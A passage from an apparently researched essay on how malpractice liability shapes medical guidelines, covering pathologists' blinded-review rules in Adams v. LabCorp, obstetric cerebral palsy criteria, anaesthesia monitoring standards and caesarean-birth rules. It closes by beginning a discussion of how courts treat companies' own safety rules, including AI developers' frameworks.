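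A change in the law would affect many guidelines at once. A court that adopted the American Law Institute's section 6(b), for instance, would raise B relative to A. If A fell to 0.05 and B rose to 0.15, the threshold would go from 25% to 75%, and members would gain from firm wording unless they ignored most of it. Societies that had been holding back for fear of lawsuits should then write firmer guidelines. But societies write for the whole country and courts would adopt the rule state by state, so the effect on any national guideline might be slow and small. Guidelines from state medical societies and hospital groups would be easier to compare.

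Committee records could show the motive more directly. Researchers could search drafts and minutes for places where "should" became "may" after a lawyer commented, though societies might not want to release these papers while their members were being sued. Some committees already keep part of this record. The physiotherapists' rules require a profile for each recommendation, with separate headings for the quality of the evidence, differences of opinion and "intentional vagueness". Where committees publish these profiles, researchers could count how often the reason given for vagueness was legal. The count would be a minimum, because committees may not admit to a legal motive in a published document.

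## Have medical bodies written guidelines to protect their members in court?

At least two medical bodies, both societies of laboratory specialists, have written guidelines to protect their members in court. Their 1998 rules set out how a patient should prove that a laboratory had missed a cancer, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a judge had been wrong to rely on them. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists is accused of doing something similar in its reports on the causes of brain and nerve injuries in newborn babies. This is harder to settle, because the reports contain real science and the College later dropped criteria that had helped defendants.

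This is a different charge from softening, because these documents firmly favour the defendant. They mostly concern how to explain or prove an injury, so a patient's lawyer can rarely accuse a doctor of breaking them. An ordinary guideline helps some members in court and hurts others, but these documents hurt almost no one except patients.

### The missed cancer and the blinded review

The facts of the laboratory case come from *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a 2014 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Christina Adams had five Pap smears between January 2006 and September 2008. In this test, a doctor scrapes cells from the cervix and a laboratory checks them for early signs of cancer. At LabCorp, technicians screen the slides under a microscope, and if they find nothing abnormal, no pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue)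 looks at the slides. In August 2009 Adams saw her doctor about bleeding and learned that she had cervical cancer that had already spread to her lymph nodes. She and her husband sued, arguing that the technicians had overlooked abnormal cells.

Their expert was Dorothy Rosenthal, a professor of pathology at Johns Hopkins who had trained such technicians for more than forty years and had helped develop the terms they use to classify cells. She spent about 90 minutes on the slides at LabCorp's laboratory in Atlanta and concluded that the technicians had fallen below the standard of care, which she defined as what a new graduate should be able to spot. She knew that Adams had cancer and did not look at any other patient's slides.

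LabCorp objected that her profession did not review slides this way for lawsuits. The College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Cytopathology had each issued guidelines for these reviews. Both organizations asked anyone alleging negligence to arrange a blinded review, in which reviewers examine the disputed slides mixed in with normal and abnormal slides from other patients, without knowing which patient each slide came from or who developed cancer. The College preferred several reviewers and wanted nobody to infer negligence unless they consistently found that the laboratory had missed something significant. It said that an unblinded review "cannot establish a deviation from the standard of practice".

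In 2012, the trial judge in *Adams et al v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, agreed with LabCorp. The judge called blinded review the standard of Rosenthal's profession and refused to let her testify about the technicians' care. Her own evidence made that ruling easier. She had agreed that a blinded review was the best method and said she would have done one if she had had the roughly $9,000 it would cost. She had also admitted to a "bent toward a plaintiff who has developed cervical cancer". The judge added that the societies' exact procedure might not be the only acceptable one. But without Rosenthal, the couple had no expert on the standard of care, and they lost without a trial.

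### Why the appeal court gave the guidelines little weight

The appeal court reversed the decision in July 2014. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling, federal judges must keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury, and they may ask whether scientists generally accept the expert's method. The appeal court held that the question is whether scientists accept the method in their ordinary work, not how much proof they think a court should demand when someone sues them.

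The court pointed out that the guidelines covered how courts should judge technicians, not how technicians should read slides, and the pathologists' college had put the heading "Policy" on its version. Both societies also urged the parties to consider mediation or arbitration before going to court. The judges had never seen an industry group try to define what evidence courts should accept against its own members, and LabCorp's lawyer could not name another example. The court asked why drug companies or prison guards couldn't do the same if pathologists could.

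The rules also required a blinded review only from the person alleging negligence, with no similar requirement for the defence. LabCorp's own expert, Seena Aisner, had also examined the slides unblinded. The cytopathologists' society asserted that knowing the outcome "inevitably biases" a reviewer, but neither society cited evidence of how often this happens or how much difference it makes. Courts normally let the jury assess an expert's bias after cross-examination.

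Judge Emilio Garza wrote separately because he thought Rosenthal had used professional judgement rather than a "methodology". He did not dissent from the court's view of the guidelines.

### Was blinded review a bad idea?

There are good scientific reasons for blinded review. Barbara Crothers, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the pathologists' college, says in the college's magazine that when laboratories re-examine old "negative" slides from patients who later developed a serious abnormality, they can find something atypical in as many as 50% to 90% of them (Paxton 2015). Some of those slides will have been misread, but a reviewer who knows the outcome also searches harder. Crothers says a technician spends at most ten minutes on a slide. Rosenthal spent 90 minutes on five smears, an average of 18 minutes each, though she may have spent some of that time taking photographs.

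Jack Bierig, a lawyer who helped develop the college's guidelines, compares blinded review to a police line-up, where a witness has to pick the suspect out of several people. *A regrettable Eleventh Circuit expert testimony ruling*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also calls the guidelines a sensible way to keep an expert's partisanship out of her testimony.

The problem is making it compulsory for one side. Suppose nine out of ten competent technicians would catch the abnormality on a particular slide, so that missing it looks careless. Five reviewers then examine the slide independently. If "consistent" means that all five must spot the abnormality, the patient passes the test only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If three out of five is enough, she passes 99% of the time. A medical society that wants to protect its members can do so by choosing a strict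 definition of "consistent", without saying anything false about science.

Claims fell after the guidelines came out. The Doctors Company, a large liability insurer, averaged 19.7 claims a year over Pap smears and similar tests from 1995 to 1997, seven a year from 1998 to 2003, and 1.4 a year from 2004 to 2010. Marshall Austin, a pathologist who has advised the college's committee, concedes that the guidelines may not have been the cause. They were probably not the main cause. The same insurer's claims over melanoma and breast specimens, which the guidelines did not cover, also declined significantly. Laboratories had also adopted better ways of preparing slides and machines that pick out suspicious areas.

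The pathologists' college decided in December 2014 to keep its guidelines with minor edits. Bierig thinks the court was wrong to see bad faith. He compares publishing such guidelines to filing an amicus brief, which the judge is free to disagree with. That is a fair defence of publishing an opinion, but LabCorp had persuaded a judge to exclude a witness because of these guidelines. Bierig suggests that the guidelines should apply equally to both sides' experts and explain their reasons.

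Defendants still have plenty of options under the ruling. LabCorp could still ask Rosenthal in front of a jury why she had not done a blinded review. Law360's *11th Circ. Pushback On Professional Litigation Guides* (2014) describes the opinion as narrow, and Hall, who helped draft the American Law Institute's rule on guidelines, reads it as rejecting one untrustworthy set of guidelines, not defendants' use of guidelines in general.

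### The obstetricians' criteria for brain injury

Obstetricians had even more reason to worry about lawsuits. A 2003 editorial in Contemporary OB/GYN, *Educating ourselves and the public about cerebral palsy*, describes failure to prevent cerebral palsy as the most common reason people sue obstetricians and the source of the largest jury awards. Cerebral palsy is a lasting disorder of movement caused by brain damage early in life. Parents who sue often argue that the baby ran short of oxygen during labour and that the doctor should have operated sooner.

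In January 2003 the obstetricians' college and the American Academy of Pediatrics issued a joint report on the subject. Their press release, ACOG and AAP's *Most Newborn Brain Injuries Do Not Occur During Childbirth* (2003), attributed most cases to events before labour. The report also set out four "essential" criteria for deciding that a lack of oxygen during labour could have caused a child's cerebral palsy. The college's own summary, in Relias Media's *Cerebral palsy not usually related to birth process*, requires all four:

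- severe acidity in blood taken from the umbilical cord at delivery
- moderate or severe neonatal encephalopathy (disturbed brain function in the first days of life) in a baby born at 34 weeks or later
- cerebral palsy of one of two particular types
- no other identifiable cause, such as an infection, an injury or a genetic disorder

A list like this is hard on patients because every criterion must be met, just as a unanimous panel requires every reviewer to agree. If each criterion were present in 90% of babies injured by a lack of oxygen in labour, and the criteria were independent, only 66% of those babies would meet all four. The first criterion also depends on a blood sample that the delivery staff have to take, so if the list were read literally, a family whose hospital never took one would lose.

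The report's headline statistic could also mislead a juror who heard it alone. Among babies with neonatal encephalopathy, 69% had risk factors only from before labour, 25% had risk factors from both before and during labour, 4% had evidence only of a lack of oxygen during labour, and 2% had no known risk factor. The college summarised this as about 70% of cases arising before labour. But a trial is about one baby, and lawyers choose their cases. If, out of 1,000 such babies, lawyers took 2% of the cases with no sign of trouble in labour and 10% of the others, they would bring about 14 suits of the first kind and 29 of the second. Two-thirds of the children in court would then have had a risk factor during labour.

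### How defendants used the report, and how the college defends it

Lawyers immediately saw that the report could help defendants. Post (2003), in *Cerebral Palsy*, told lawyers that the report might be a new obstacle to proving causation if juries believed it. Relias Media's article *Cerebral palsy report* predicted that it would be a boon for defendants but not an insurmountable burden for patients, and that patients' lawyers would attack it as biased.

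Litigation and Trial, a patients' lawyer's blog, complains that after 2003 the report was "front and center" in the defence of birth-injury suits across the country, although it contained no recommendations on diagnosis or treatment. Miller & Zois, a law firm that represents patients, explains that defence lawyers put the report before juries in the same ways as a guideline, through their experts or by cross-examining the patient's. *Protecting the Legal Rights of the Child* (2010), a reply to a defence lawyer's article, accuses the college of having taken the same position for three decades.

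The college's supporters can point to the report's history. Hankins and Speer (2003), in *Defining the pathogenesis and pathophysiology of neonatal encephalopathy and cerebral palsy*, write that a task force spent three years reviewing earlier criteria against new research. The blog Litigation and Trial says, as a criticism, that most of the criteria came from a template an international task force published in 1999. That origin makes it less likely that the college invented the criteria for American courtrooms.

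Evidence also suggests that doctors can prevent fewer of these injuries than juries may suppose. Among babies born at term, the rate of cerebral palsy has stayed at about 1.4 to 1.8 per 1,000 while caesareans have become much more common. If faster surgery prevented many cases, the rate ought to have fallen, unless doctors were operating on the wrong babies. According to the college's summary, when doctors used worrying heart-rate tracings to predict cerebral palsy, 99% of the alarms were false. This is a good reason not to operate at every alarm, but a jury can learn much less from it about a child who had both a worrying tracing and cerebral palsy, because the false alarms all concern babies who turned out not to have the condition.

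In 2014 the college stopped calling any of the criteria essential. D'Alton, Hankins and colleagues (2014), in *Executive summary*, introduced the second edition of its report, *Neonatal Encephalopathy and Neurologic Outcome*. In that edition, the college concedes that no definitive test can identify a baby whose brain injury came from an event in labour, and asks doctors to assess every possible cause instead.

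*Updates on neonatal encephalopathy and cerebral palsy* (Lockwood, 2014) shows both motives. Charles Lockwood, a medical school dean, opens by complaining about the "misinformation and recklessness" of lawyers' websites and welcomes the new edition as a remedy. He then reports that brain scans point to a "far more common role" for events around birth than the first edition suggested. Up to 80% of cases in babies born at term seem to involve a recent injury, although the scans cannot show whether it happened during labour or in the few days before or after. He reconciles this with the older figures by suggesting that problems earlier in pregnancy make a baby more vulnerable to a lack of oxygen in labour. If so, a risk factor from before labour does not rule out an injury during it.

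An organisation that cared only about winning lawsuits would have had little reason to publish the revision, but defendants had eleven years to use the stricter criteria. The new uncertainty may also help them, since the patient has to prove the cause. SGB Law, another firm that represents patients, says the college wrote the second edition for lawsuits too, and objects that it lacks clear criteria. Patients' lawyers have attacked the college both for having firm criteria and for dropping them, so their complaints are weak evidence of its motives.

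### Nerve injuries in the shoulder

The college's other 2014 report is about the brachial plexus, a network of nerves that runs from the neck to the arm. These nerves can stretch or tear when a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Parents who sue usually say that the doctor pulled too hard on the baby's head.

AMA's *Banning expert testimony from liability cases* describes a Wisconsin suit of this kind that the Bayer family brought against Dr Dobbins. Dobbins said he had pulled only gently and that the mother's contractions and pushing had caused the injury. His four experts relied on dozens of studies, many connected with the obstetricians' college, including its statement that the injury "has been shown to occur entirely unrelated to traction". The family asked the judge to exclude all expert testimony on this theory.

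The trial judge did so, but in 2016 the Wisconsin Court of Appeals reversed the order and allowed the experts to testify. Although this ruling helped the doctor and the one in *Adams* helped the patient, both appeal courts let qualified experts testify and left the jury to decide how far to believe them.

The college's claim matters because an injured arm is often the parents' best evidence that somebody pulled too hard. If the injury sometimes happens without pulling, the arm alone cannot prove it. But jurors need to know whether "sometimes" means one case in two or one in a hundred. They should also ask how the researchers knew that nobody had pulled. If the researchers relied on the doctor's own delivery notes, their evidence came from the person who could be blamed for the injury.

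### Financial and legal interests

Most complaints about self-interest in guidelines concern money. Stewart and Peck, the patients' lawyers who oppose the American Law Institute's rule, cite Connecticut's antitrust investigation of the Infectious Diseases Society of America over its Lyme disease guideline. In 2008 the state's attorney general said the process for writing the guideline had been flawed, and the society agreed to reassess it under an independent arbiter. The review panel later upheld the recommendations, so the flaws in the process did not necessarily make the advice bad. Stewart and Peck also cite a 2012 survey by Justin Kung and colleagues, who found little if any progress over two decades in meeting the Institute of Medicine's standards for guidelines.

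Specialists sometimes defend their income by fighting other people's guidelines. Hall describes how orthopaedic surgeons, protecting a lucrative business in back operations, campaigned against the federal agency that worked on guidelines and almost persuaded Congress to stop funding it.

A legal interest differs from an interest in getting more work. A radiologists' society that recommends mammograms every year instead of every two years doubles its members' screening work. A report on the causes of cerebral palsy brings obstetricians no extra work, but it may spare them a ruinous verdict. Asking committee members about payments from drug companies would not reveal this interest. A society also could not easily remove the members who have it, because nearly every practising obstetrician might be sued.

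The research that critics cite therefore provides little evidence about whether medical societies slant their conclusions for legal reasons. One could test this by comparing expert bodies in countries where patients sue doctors with those in countries that compensate injured patients without proof of fault. If both groups read the same studies and only the first found that doctors were rarely to blame, liability would be a likely explanation. The international template of 1999 is slight evidence against that explanation for cerebral palsy, though obstetricians outside America also face lawsuits.

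### How can a judge tell which standards to trust?

The appeal court in *Adams* first considered why a standard was written, reasoning that one people use in their daily work deserves more trust than one they wrote for use in litigation. The court did not make this an absolute rule, and accepted that fingerprint analysis and other forensic methods can be reliable even though they are mainly used in law enforcement and in court. It objected to a group whose expertise lay elsewhere promoting a policy that would help its members in litigation. The 2003 report on brain injury falls somewhere in between. Defendants found it very useful, but its claims about causes were scientific claims that new evidence could correct and later did correct.

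It matters who writes a guideline because some writers have less at stake. Hall's preferred example of an authoritative source is the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose members are not allowed to have substantial conflicts of interest. The pathologists and cytopathologists wrote their own litigation rules. The obstetricians worked with paediatricians in 2003, which is some reassurance because paediatricians do not deliver babies and so have less at stake.

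A judge assessing a guideline's method can ask what evidence it cites and whether it holds both sides to the same rule. The second question is easier for a judge with no scientific training. In *Adams*, answering it only required looking at what LabCorp's own expert had done.

The societies issued their guidelines eight years before Adams's first smear, so they cannot have written them to defeat her claim. But they issued them after a surge in lawsuits, and the idea came from a 1996 conference on liability and quality. A standard can also be too old. A defendant who relied on the "essential" criteria in 2013 was quoting a list that the college would soon abandon. Bierig recommends that societies review their guidelines at least every three years, while the American Law Institute's drafters have left courts to decide how current a guideline must be.

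Purpose is the easiest of these features to disguise. The pathologists put "litigation" in the title of their guidelines, and Stewart and Peck doubt that any society will be "even remotely as transparent" again. Judges will then have to infer a guideline's purpose from who wrote it, what evidence they used and when they published it.

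## When did legal pressure make medical standards stricter?

Legal pressure clearly made standards stricter in anaesthesia. Expensive lawsuits led Harvard's hospitals to write mandatory rules in 1985, and the national society adopted similar ones a year later. Accidents and insurance premiums then fell sharply, although new equipment and improvements already under way also contributed. A stricter rule on labour after a caesarean had a worse result, because many hospitals stopped offering the option instead of complying.

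### Harvard's anaesthetists write a mandatory rule

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports similar national figures. Eichhorn chaired the committee that wrote Harvard's rules, so he knows the story well but is not neutral. In a typical case, a patient went without oxygen because a breathing tube was in the gullet instead of the windpipe, or a ventilator had come disconnected, and nobody noticed in time.

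Harvard's hospitals insured themselves, so they paid for their own doctors' mistakes. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) report in *From the Literature* that the insurer asked whether anaesthesia accidents were preventable, which led the anaesthesia department to set up a committee. The committee could draw on 13 years of the specialty's losses. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes the resulting standards as mandatory, affordable and technically achievable in every setting. The department met no resistance to them, although it had expected some.

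Eichhorn took the unpublished rules to a new committee of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), and the society adopted its own version in October 1986. Qualified staff had to stay in the room throughout, which ended the habit of leaving a patient on a ventilator during a break. They had to use a device that measured the oxygen in the gas the patient breathed in and an alarm that sounded if the ventilator became disconnected, display the heart's rhythm continuously, and measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes.

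Two important newer devices were the pulse oximeter, which tracks the oxygen in a patient's blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and so shows whether the breathing tube is in the right place. In 1986 the society only "encouraged" their use because many hospitals did not yet have them. It required oximeters in 1989 and capnographs later.

Both committees deliberately called their rules "standards of care" rather than guidelines. Eichhorn writes that a doctor who wilfully departed from them and injured a patient was certain to lose in court, and that this gave everyone a reason to comply. A society worried about lawsuits against its members would normally avoid such wording, but the anaesthetists could accept it because most of them already did much of what the rules required, and the resolution passed easily.

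### Insurers pay for compliance

*Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes how insurers rewarded anaesthetists who followed the standards. In 1987 the Joint Underwriting Association, a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts, agreed to discounts for anaesthetists who followed the standards and also used the two new devices where appropriate. It set each specialty's premium as a multiple of what the lowest-risk doctors paid, and it cut the anaesthetists' multiple from 5 to 3 in three years. The last column below deducts the 20% discount on one common type of policy.

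| Policy year | Multiple | Listed premium | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 5.0 | $24,268 | |
| From July 1988 | 4.0 | $20,210 | $16,168 |
| From July 1989 | 3.5 | $20,088 | $16,070 |
| From July 1990 | 3.0 | $17,219 | $13,775 |

By 1990 a participating anaesthetist was paying 43% less in premiums than before. Insurers in Texas and Kansas gave 25% discounts for following the ASA standards, and one in Louisiana required oximeters. A California insurer was writing the standards into its anaesthesia policies, according to *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* in the APSF Newsletter.

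Eichhorn reports that premiums at Harvard fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991, including a 33% cut in 1989. Not all of that was due to safer anaesthesia, because the 1989 cut included a reduction the insurer gave to every specialty, according to Holzer (1989) in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*.

Comparing anaesthetists with other doctors avoids that problem. Pierce (1989) reports in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* that in the 1970s anaesthesia produced about 3.5% of American malpractice claims and 11% of their cost. By 1989, at the large insurer St. Paul, it still produced 3.5% of claims but only 3.6% of the cost. The average anaesthesia claim had therefore gone from costing about three times as much as other claims to costing about the same. The two sets of figures come from different sources, but the change is too large to dismiss.

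### How much credit do the standards deserve?

The accident counts are much smaller than one might expect from the premium figures. In 1989 Eichhorn analysed about a million anaesthetics given to healthy or nearly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. Between 1976 and 1988, anaesthesia alone caused 11 major accidents during surgery, only one of them after the standards took effect in mid-1985. The difference was not statistically significant. If about a quarter of the operations came after that date and the risk never changed, at most one of the 11 accidents would fall in the later period about 20% of the time.

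A later review, which added more patients, found that catastrophic accidents had fallen more than fivefold. Eichhorn argues that a controlled trial was never possible, because leaving patients unmonitored would have been unethical and the trial would have needed an enormous number of patients. He is right about the number. If one patient in 100,000 has a catastrophe, researchers would need about 1.5 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fivefold fall.

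The Massachusetts insurer's figures for injuries from lack of oxygen look more dramatic. Pierce counts 27 major claims in the 18 months to the end of 1986, while Turpin, using a report by the same insurer, gives an earlier average of six to eight claims a year. The two must have counted differently, but both report a drop to zero in 1988. Turpin adds that the insurer received six such claims in the second half of 1987, none involving an anaesthetist who had joined the discount scheme. That could mean the monitoring worked, or that more careful doctors joined first.

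Some of the improvement came before the standards. APSF Newsletter's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987) says mishaps had seemed to be falling for several years and insurers had already begun to cut anaesthetists' ratings. Claims also fell at one Colorado insurer that neither required its anaesthetists to follow its safety guidelines nor paid them to. Pierce, who had started the ASA's standards committee as its president, believed the standards and the new devices were responsible "to a considerable extent", but he also credited better training, better-qualified doctors, better-run departments and more interest in managing risk.

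Together, the figures are strong evidence that anaesthesia became safer and fairly good evidence that closer monitoring was a major reason. They are much weaker evidence that the monitoring had to be mandatory. The standards and discounts probably just led reluctant doctors to buy machines sooner than most of them would have anyway, but that would still have saved lives.

Eichhorn thinks the anaesthetists' society is "highly unlikely" to write any new detailed standards of care, partly because the legal consequences are so great. Its committee now produces "practice parameters", based on exhaustive reviews of the research.

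### Obstetric guidelines as a condition of cover

Liability insurers in Utah and Colorado enforced their obstetric guidelines through their power to refuse coverage, whereas a medical society can only urge its members to follow a rule. In an interview with MDedge, a Dr Stanchfield recalls that actuaries warned the Utah company in 1985 that it would soon be unable to insure obstetrics because it could not collect enough in premiums. He says claims for an injured baby started at a million dollars.

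Mello points out that a liability insurer has more reason than a health insurer to care about the quality of treatment, because it saves money when patients are not harmed. But she cites a warning that insurers' guidelines may reflect legal evidence more than scientific evidence. A National Academies committee that studied obstetric insurance in the late 1980s generally approved of insurers' efforts to limit risk, but found too little data to judge whether they worked.

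Harvard's insurer, now called CRICO, took a milder approach with the obstetric guidelines it has published since 1988. According to *Early warning system promotes OB safety*, obstetricians and midwives pay significantly less if they study the guidelines, train in teams and practise for emergencies, and more than 90% of those eligible take part. Participants also have to pass a test on the guidelines. Yet CRICO's *OB Guidelines Overview* (2026) calls the guidelines a framework "rather than an inflexible set of mandates", which leaves doctors some freedom in applying them to a particular patient.

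A hospital chain that pays for claims can also make standards stricter. The Hospital Corporation of America (HCA) studied its obstetric claims and found that certain drugs and procedures led to many of them. It then required staff to take online training and introduced checklists, including one for oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. *Contemporary OB/GYN* reports that patients' outcomes improved.

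### A surgeon "immediately available"

Women who have had one caesarean can often give birth vaginally the next time, but the scar in the womb may tear during labour. Leeman and King (2011), in *Increasing Patient Access to VBAC*, put the risk of a tear at about 0.47%, against 0.03% with a planned repeat caesarean. A tear can kill the baby or cause brain damage within minutes, and the lawsuit that follows can be very expensive.

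Until 1999 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised that a doctor able to perform a caesarean should be "readily available" when a woman who had previously had a caesarean attempted a vaginal birth. Barger, Dunn and colleagues (2013) explain in *A survey of access to trial of labor in California hospitals* that the college tightened this advice after a widely publicised study and growing concern about malpractice. It changed "readily" to "immediately", which would probably exclude a doctor at home ten minutes away who might have met the earlier standard. It also added that an anaesthetist should be in the hospital 24 hours a day.

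Large hospitals usually already had a surgeon and an anaesthetist available throughout labour. Small ones had to find a surgeon and an anaesthetist who would wait through each labour, or send the women elsewhere. The hospital chain HCA gave its hospitals the choice of meeting the new criteria or no longer offering vaginal births after caesarean, and many stopped offering them. Relias Media's *VBAC risk results in strict criteria or total ban* reports that the chain's rate of these births fell from 15.3% in 2001 to 7.5% in 2004. *New Survey Shows Shrinking Options for People with Prior Cesarean* (2009), by ICAN, a group that campaigns for access to these births, counted 300 American hospitals with bans in 2004 and 821 in 2009.

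Nationally, the rate of vaginal birth among women with a previous caesarean fell from 28.3% in 1996 to 8.5% in 2006. The new wording cannot explain all of the fall, which began before 1999, and the fears that led the college to change its wording also influenced doctors and patients. But hospitals' decisions to stop offering these births altogether suggest that the rule contributed.

Barger and colleagues surveyed all 243 civilian hospitals they identified as delivering babies in California. In 2012, 57% allowed women to attempt labour after a caesarean. The figure was 83% among hospitals with more than 2,500 births a year and 24% among those with 1,000 or fewer. On average, a hospital that refused was 37 miles from one that allowed it. Between 24 and 28 of the 104 hospitals that refused could have met the college's criteria. Nurses often said the doctors there were unwilling to stay in the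 building for the whole labour. One hospital with everything it needed had stopped allowing these labours because they would take up operating time it wanted for planned caesareans.

### Was the stricter rule safer?

The college was worried about a real danger. Leeman and King's figures imply that for every 100,000 women who attempt labour instead of having a planned caesarean, about 80 more babies die around the time of birth, but about ten fewer mothers die. Repeat operations also make later pregnancies more dangerous. Placenta previa, in which the placenta blocks the way out of the womb, develops in about 1% of women with one previous caesarean and 3% of women with three.

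These figures compare labour with surgery, but the college's rule was meant to make labour safer for women who chose it. It may have done so where hospitals complied, but it took the choice away where they withdrew the service. *Stricter VBAC Guideline Does Not Affect Mortality* (Lin, 2006) summarises a study by Zweifler and colleagues that found no effect on deaths.

The rule was also inconsistent with the college's approach to other emergencies. In 2010, a National Institutes of Health panel pointed out that other unforeseen emergencies, such as the umbilical cord slipping out ahead of the baby, happen more often than a torn scar. Yet the college did not ask for a surgeon to stand by in every labour because of them. When it reviewed its advice later that year, the college acknowledged that the "immediately available" rule rested only on expert opinion.

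### Access does not recover

The 2010 revision kept the recommendation but allowed hospitals without immediate surgery to offer the service if they explained the extra risk to the patient. It also said nobody should force a woman to have another caesarean. By 2012, five California hospitals had started offering labour after a caesarean and four had stopped. Only two cited the college's new advice as a reason.

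The college has since loosened its wording further. Its current recommendation, given in Guideline Central's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (2019), is to use a hospital that can perform a caesarean if the mother's or baby's life is in immediate danger. If the hospital lacks the resources, the doctor and patient should discuss what staff it has. The recommendation no longer includes the phrase "immediately available", but CRICO's *Patients with Previous Cesarean Delivery* still calls for a physician to be "immediately available throughout active labor".

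In *Trends in Labor After Cesarean Delivery Access in the US*, Ranchoff, Geissler and colleagues (2025) used birth certificates to estimate where women could attempt labour after a caesarean between 2016 and 2021. About 16% of counties offered this option, or 31% of those with a hospital that delivered babies, and the share did not grow. The national rate of vaginal births after caesarean rose slightly over the same years. Laura Attanasio, one of the researchers, infers in UMass Amherst's *Access to Vaginal Labor After C-section is Limited* that the increase came from places that already offered the service. She names liability as one of the concerns that keep other places from offering it.

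A strict rule can do lasting damage even if it is later corrected. A hospital that closes a service loses the staff, habits and insurance terms that went with it. The college cannot restore these by rewording the rule, and the new wording does not require the hospital to reopen the service.

### What happens when the law changes its standard

All these rules came from doctors or insurers. Courts and legislatures can also change what the law requires of doctors, as many states did when they replaced the "locality rule" with a national standard. Under the locality rule, a court compared a doctor with other doctors in the same area, and the patient had to find a local expert willing to testify against a colleague.

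*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, by Michael Frakes, uses the different timing of these changes to compare states that had switched with those that had not. Doctors in different states treat similar patients very differently. If they pay attention to the legal standard, their habits should move towards the national average once courts judge them by a national standard. Frakes estimated that switching closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national rate. Patients' health did not change noticeably.

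Suppose surgeons in one state perform an operation on 30 patients in every thousand, while the national rate is 20. After the switch to a national standard, the state's rate would fall to between 25 and 27. A state that started at 10 would rise to between 13 and 15. The national standard thus required more treatment in some places and less in others, so "stricter" doesn't quite describe it.

Some of the change in practice may have come from new doctors arriving rather than existing doctors changing their minds. Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2017) found that the proportion of surgeons increased in areas with little surgery after their states adopted the national standard. A young surgeon might reasonably prefer a state where courts no longer treat cautious local habits as the norm.

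Changing how much money is at stake seems to matter less than changing the legal standard. Frakes and Jena found only a limited role for reforms such as caps on damages. They suggest this is because courts mostly judge doctors by what doctors already do. A bigger penalty for departing from custom gives a doctor who follows custom no reason to change. Practice might change more if courts judged doctors by guidelines that differed from custom, but Frakes studied a switch from one custom to another and did not test this.

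### Where a strict rule can last

An oximeter is cheap per patient because a hospital uses it in one operation after another, but a surgeon on standby is expensive. At the California average, a hospital with 600 births a year would have about 100 mothers who had had a caesarean before, and perhaps 20 of them would attempt labour. At a risk of 0.47%, a scar would tear about once every 11 years, yet the hospital would need a surgeon and an anaesthetist on hand for all 20 labours every year.

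Insurers could also check that anaesthetists were complying, because the record of an operation shows whether the monitors were on. This makes it far easier for an insurer to offer a discount for using monitors than for good judgement.

It helps if whoever writes the rule pays when patients are harmed, as Harvard's hospitals and the Utah insurer did. But they need to pay for most of the harm, including harm that doesn't lead to lawsuits. A hospital may pay millions for a baby injured when the mother's cesarean scar tears. It will probably pay nothing when a woman it refused a vaginal birth has a dangerous fourth pregnancy somewhere else. This could explain why CRICO still uses the older wording on surgeons.

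A strict rule is also safer for the group that writes it when nearly everyone is expected to comply, because members lose money in court for departing from it. The anaesthetists waited until oximeters were widely available before requiring them, so they could expect most members to comply. An insurer can secure compliance faster, because few doctors can afford to practise without cover.

Another weakness of the caesarean rule was that it applied only if hospitals let women attempt labour. Hospitals could avoid it by planning a caesarean instead, which was legal and convenient. They could not avoid the anaesthesia standards this way, because they cannot operate without anaesthetics.

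These conditions are a reasonable but untested guess, since they come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known. *Helling v. Carey*, the Washington glaucoma ruling that doctors and insurers fought, fits them fairly well because the test was cheap, but a court had imposed it on doctors who rarely gave it to younger patients.

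## How do courts treat a company's own safety rules, including those of AI developers?

American courts usually let a jury hear about a company's own safety rules, but they do not treat those rules as the legal standard. Whether the company followed them therefore does not settle whether it was careful enough. Some courts exclude evidence of rules that require more than the law does, because they do not want to punish companies for being cautious. No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI developer was negligent for departing from its own safety framework, but California has made such departures unlawful for large developers.

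### Three ways to use a company's rule

Suppose a warehouse company's handbook requires forklift drivers to stop at every blind corner, and a driver fails to stop and hits a visitor. The visitor's lawyer can show the jury the handbook as evidence of what a careful company would do. If the driver did stop, the company can use the handbook for the same purpose.

The lawyer could also argue that the company took on a legal duty to the visitor when it wrote the rule. Courts are harder to persuade of this, and the visitor usually has to show that she relied on the rule or that the company increased her risk. She might succeed if she stepped out because a sign said that forklifts always stop, but probably not if she had never heard of the rule.

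Finally, the company might have advertised that its drivers always stop, even though it knew many did not. The handbook then helps show that the company misled people. A customer or a government may be able to sue over that even if no forklift has hit anyone.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026) discuss decisions of each kind in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a maritime case against an electricity company, a federal court treated the company's internal standards as relevant to whether it had taken due care, but not as binding. The company's failure to comply with a condition of a federal permit mattered more and contributed to a finding of negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can by itself prove a breach of duty.

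The *Syngenta* corn litigation (2017) illustrates how hard it is to argue that a company took on a duty. The plaintiffs, who had suffered purely financial losses, argued that the seed company had voluntarily undertaken to follow an industry policy, but the court disagreed. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), which involved a claim about misleading statements, a judge allowed expert evidence that a company had promoted its compliance with a technical standard without testing for it.

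### Rules that ask for more than the law does

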